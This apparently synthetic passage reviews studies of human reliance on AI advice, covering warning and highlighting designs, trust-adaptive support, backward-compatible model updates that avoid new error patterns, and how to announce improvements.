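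They tried three changes to the advice. One added a reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had generated with high uncertainty. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the reasoning. The table gives the results for logic questions on which people had first disagreed with the model.

| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
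|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people follow wrong advice less often. They also seem to have made people follow right advice less often, but those drops were not statistically significant. The drop in following helpful advice was clearer with the jars. When the advice left out the final number, the share of people who moved at all toward bad advice fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved toward helpful advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

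The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. This is odd, because the same reminder appeared with every answer and so couldn't show people which ones were wrong. Perhaps it prompted them to reread the argument. But the result comes from two questions and has a *p* value of 0.04 among dozens of comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder they see every day.

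Whether such a trade is worth making depends on how good the tool is. If half of the disputed advice is right, people choose correctly between their own answer and the model's in 55% of disagreements with unchanged advice and 57% with highlighting. If 80% is right and people follow right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the figures are 62% and 54%. By the same calculation, highlighting stops being worthwhile when more than about 56% of disputed advice is right, and leaving out the answer stops being worthwhile when more than about 70% is. These break-even points are rough because they depend on drops that might be due to chance.

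A tool can cross these points as it improves. In the earlier example, the aid's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, and the share of disagreements in which it was right rose from 50% to 79%. A warning that helped the user slightly before the update could therefore hurt her afterwards.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) also found that the best design depends on the AI's performance. It compared an AI that recommended an answer with two that supported the decision less directly, a "Devil's Advocate" and an "Analyzer". The Devil's Advocate reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. The Analyzer reduced both, but only when the AI performed badly.

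### Responding to the user's trust

A tool could encourage people when they are too wary of it and caution them when they are too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms. Each person worked through 30 problems with an AI system, learned the correct answer each time, and then rated their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

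Those ratings predicted what the doctors did next. They accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

The researchers then had the system explain its answer when a user's trust was below 5, and give reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. In one experiment, 60 people answered science questions with a real language model, and half of them received this adaptive support. When trust was low, people rejected 44% of right answers with the support, compared with 65% without it. When trust was high, they accepted 42% of wrong answers with the support, compared with 56% without it. Across low-trust and high-trust cases combined, the support raised the share of correct final decisions from 58% to 68%. These figures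 cover only cases where the person had first disagreed with the model.

The timing of explanations seems to matter. In experiments with a simulated AI system, people who saw a supporting explanation every time gained less than those who saw one only when their trust was low, and doctors who saw one every time made worse decisions. A compulsory ten-second pause when trust was high also reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, showing a ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help, and the message was untrue because the system did no extra reasoning.

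Some of the apparent gain in these comparisons may come from comparing different people and problems. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but the support could change people's later trust, and so change which people and problems made up the moments of low or high trust.

A larger obstacle is that people at work don't rate their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from the record of each session, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The estimates correlated with people's ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51, and no method was good at identifying moments of low or high trust.

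The fixed cut-offs are also a problem if the tool improves. A rating of 9 may be too high for the simulated system, which was right 71% of the time at best, but reasonable for one that is right 98% of the time. If the developer kept the same cut-offs, the improved tool would keep giving people reasons to doubt answers that were nearly always right. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that it may be better to respond to the gap between trust and the tool's real ability.

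### When a better version makes different mistakes

People who use a tool for long enough learn where it fails as well as how often, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can rely on it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but it now makes its errors on elderly patients, whose predictions she no longer checks.

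Bansal and colleagues had workers on Mechanical Turk play a game in which they decided whether boxes on an assembly line were defective. An AI assistant gave an answer for each box. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16. Players could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. The assistant was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares.

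After 75 of the 150 boxes, the assistant's accuracy rose to 85%. Some players got a new version that made no new kinds of mistake, and their results improved. Others got one that made mistakes on boxes the old version had got right. They did worse than if there had been no update, because they had to learn the pattern again.

The potential size of this effect can be calculated from the game's payments. Suppose a player knows exactly which 20% of boxes the old version gets wrong, and has the answer computed for those. The new version gets 15% of all boxes wrong, and in the worst case these are all boxes where she has learned to accept the tool's answer.

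| Situation | Average earnings per box |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 3.2 cents |
| After it, errors only where she expects them, same habits | 3.2 cents |
| After it, errors all in new places, same habits | 0.2 cents |
| After it, she accepts every answer | 1.0 cent |
| After it, she has learned the new pattern | 3.4 cents |

This player could estimate the improved assistant's reliability perfectly and still earn less than before. If she responded by accepting everything, she would earn 1 cent per box, which is more than her old habits would now earn her but less than a third of what she earned with the less accurate version.

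Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the worst case above, it is 65/80, or 0.81. They trained real prediction models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The models trained on 5,000 examples performed better, but their compatibility scores ranged from only 0.40 to 0.76.

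To reduce new errors, the researchers changed what the training process minimises:

new loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × (loss on cases the old version got right)

The added term increases the penalty for an error that the old version would have avoided, and a larger *λ* increases it further. Developers could at first gain compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could require a real loss. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), the conference version of the work, also reports that developers can choose the balance between compatibility and accuracy.

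*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) takes this further by fitting updates to individual users, since a new error matters less to someone who never meets the cases it affects. In one test, this improved the trade-off by about 13% on average, but the gain varied greatly between users. These "users" were groups in a data set, such as husbands and wives, so the test doesn't show whether personalised updates would help people make better decisions.

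### Announcing and releasing an improvement

Users learn about an improvement only slowly from experience, as in the vessel experiments, and those who have stopped using the tool may never learn about it. Improvements are worth announcing because an announcement could reach these former users.

But an announcement that gives only the new accuracy figure could mislead people who have learned where the old version fails. If the player in the box game read only "Now right 85% of the time", she would not know that the errors had moved. It would be more useful to tell her that the assistant now handles blue squares correctly but makes mistakes on large red circles. Bansal and colleagues similarly suggest that explaining how a model has changed could help users adapt. Their experiment compared kinds of update, not ways of announcing them, so this advice is inferred from their result and was not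 tested.

A developer can compute the compatibility score before release by running both versions on the same cases. This requires knowing the right answers but doesn't require a user study. If the score is low, the new errors deserve more attention in the announcement than the overall gain. Results from the box game support avoiding new errors when doing so lowers accuracy only slightly, but the game used artificial boxes and a pattern of mistakes much simpler than most real tools have.

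Showing the parts of the calculation where mistakes occur is the best-supported interface change. Two experiments found that this helped people accept right advice, but neither found that it helped them reject wrong advice, and both mainly tested students on similar missions. Confidence displays have weaker support, and a developer who uses one should at least check that answers marked 90% confident are right about 90% of the time. Warnings and trust cut-offs chosen for an old version need to be retested with the new one. This recommendation rests on the arithmetic of disputed advice, because none of these experiments kept a warning in place while the tool improved.

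To test whether any of this works, a developer could give the new version to a random half of users and an announcement to a random half of each group. Everyone would estimate the tool's accuracy, and the developer would record separately how often they accepted right and wrong advice. If people who got no announcement accepted right advice more often with the new version, but their accuracy estimates hadn't changed, they would be benefiting from an improvement they hadn't noticed. If the announcement led people to accept both right and wrong advice more often, it would have made them more compliant without helping them see the tool's mistakes.
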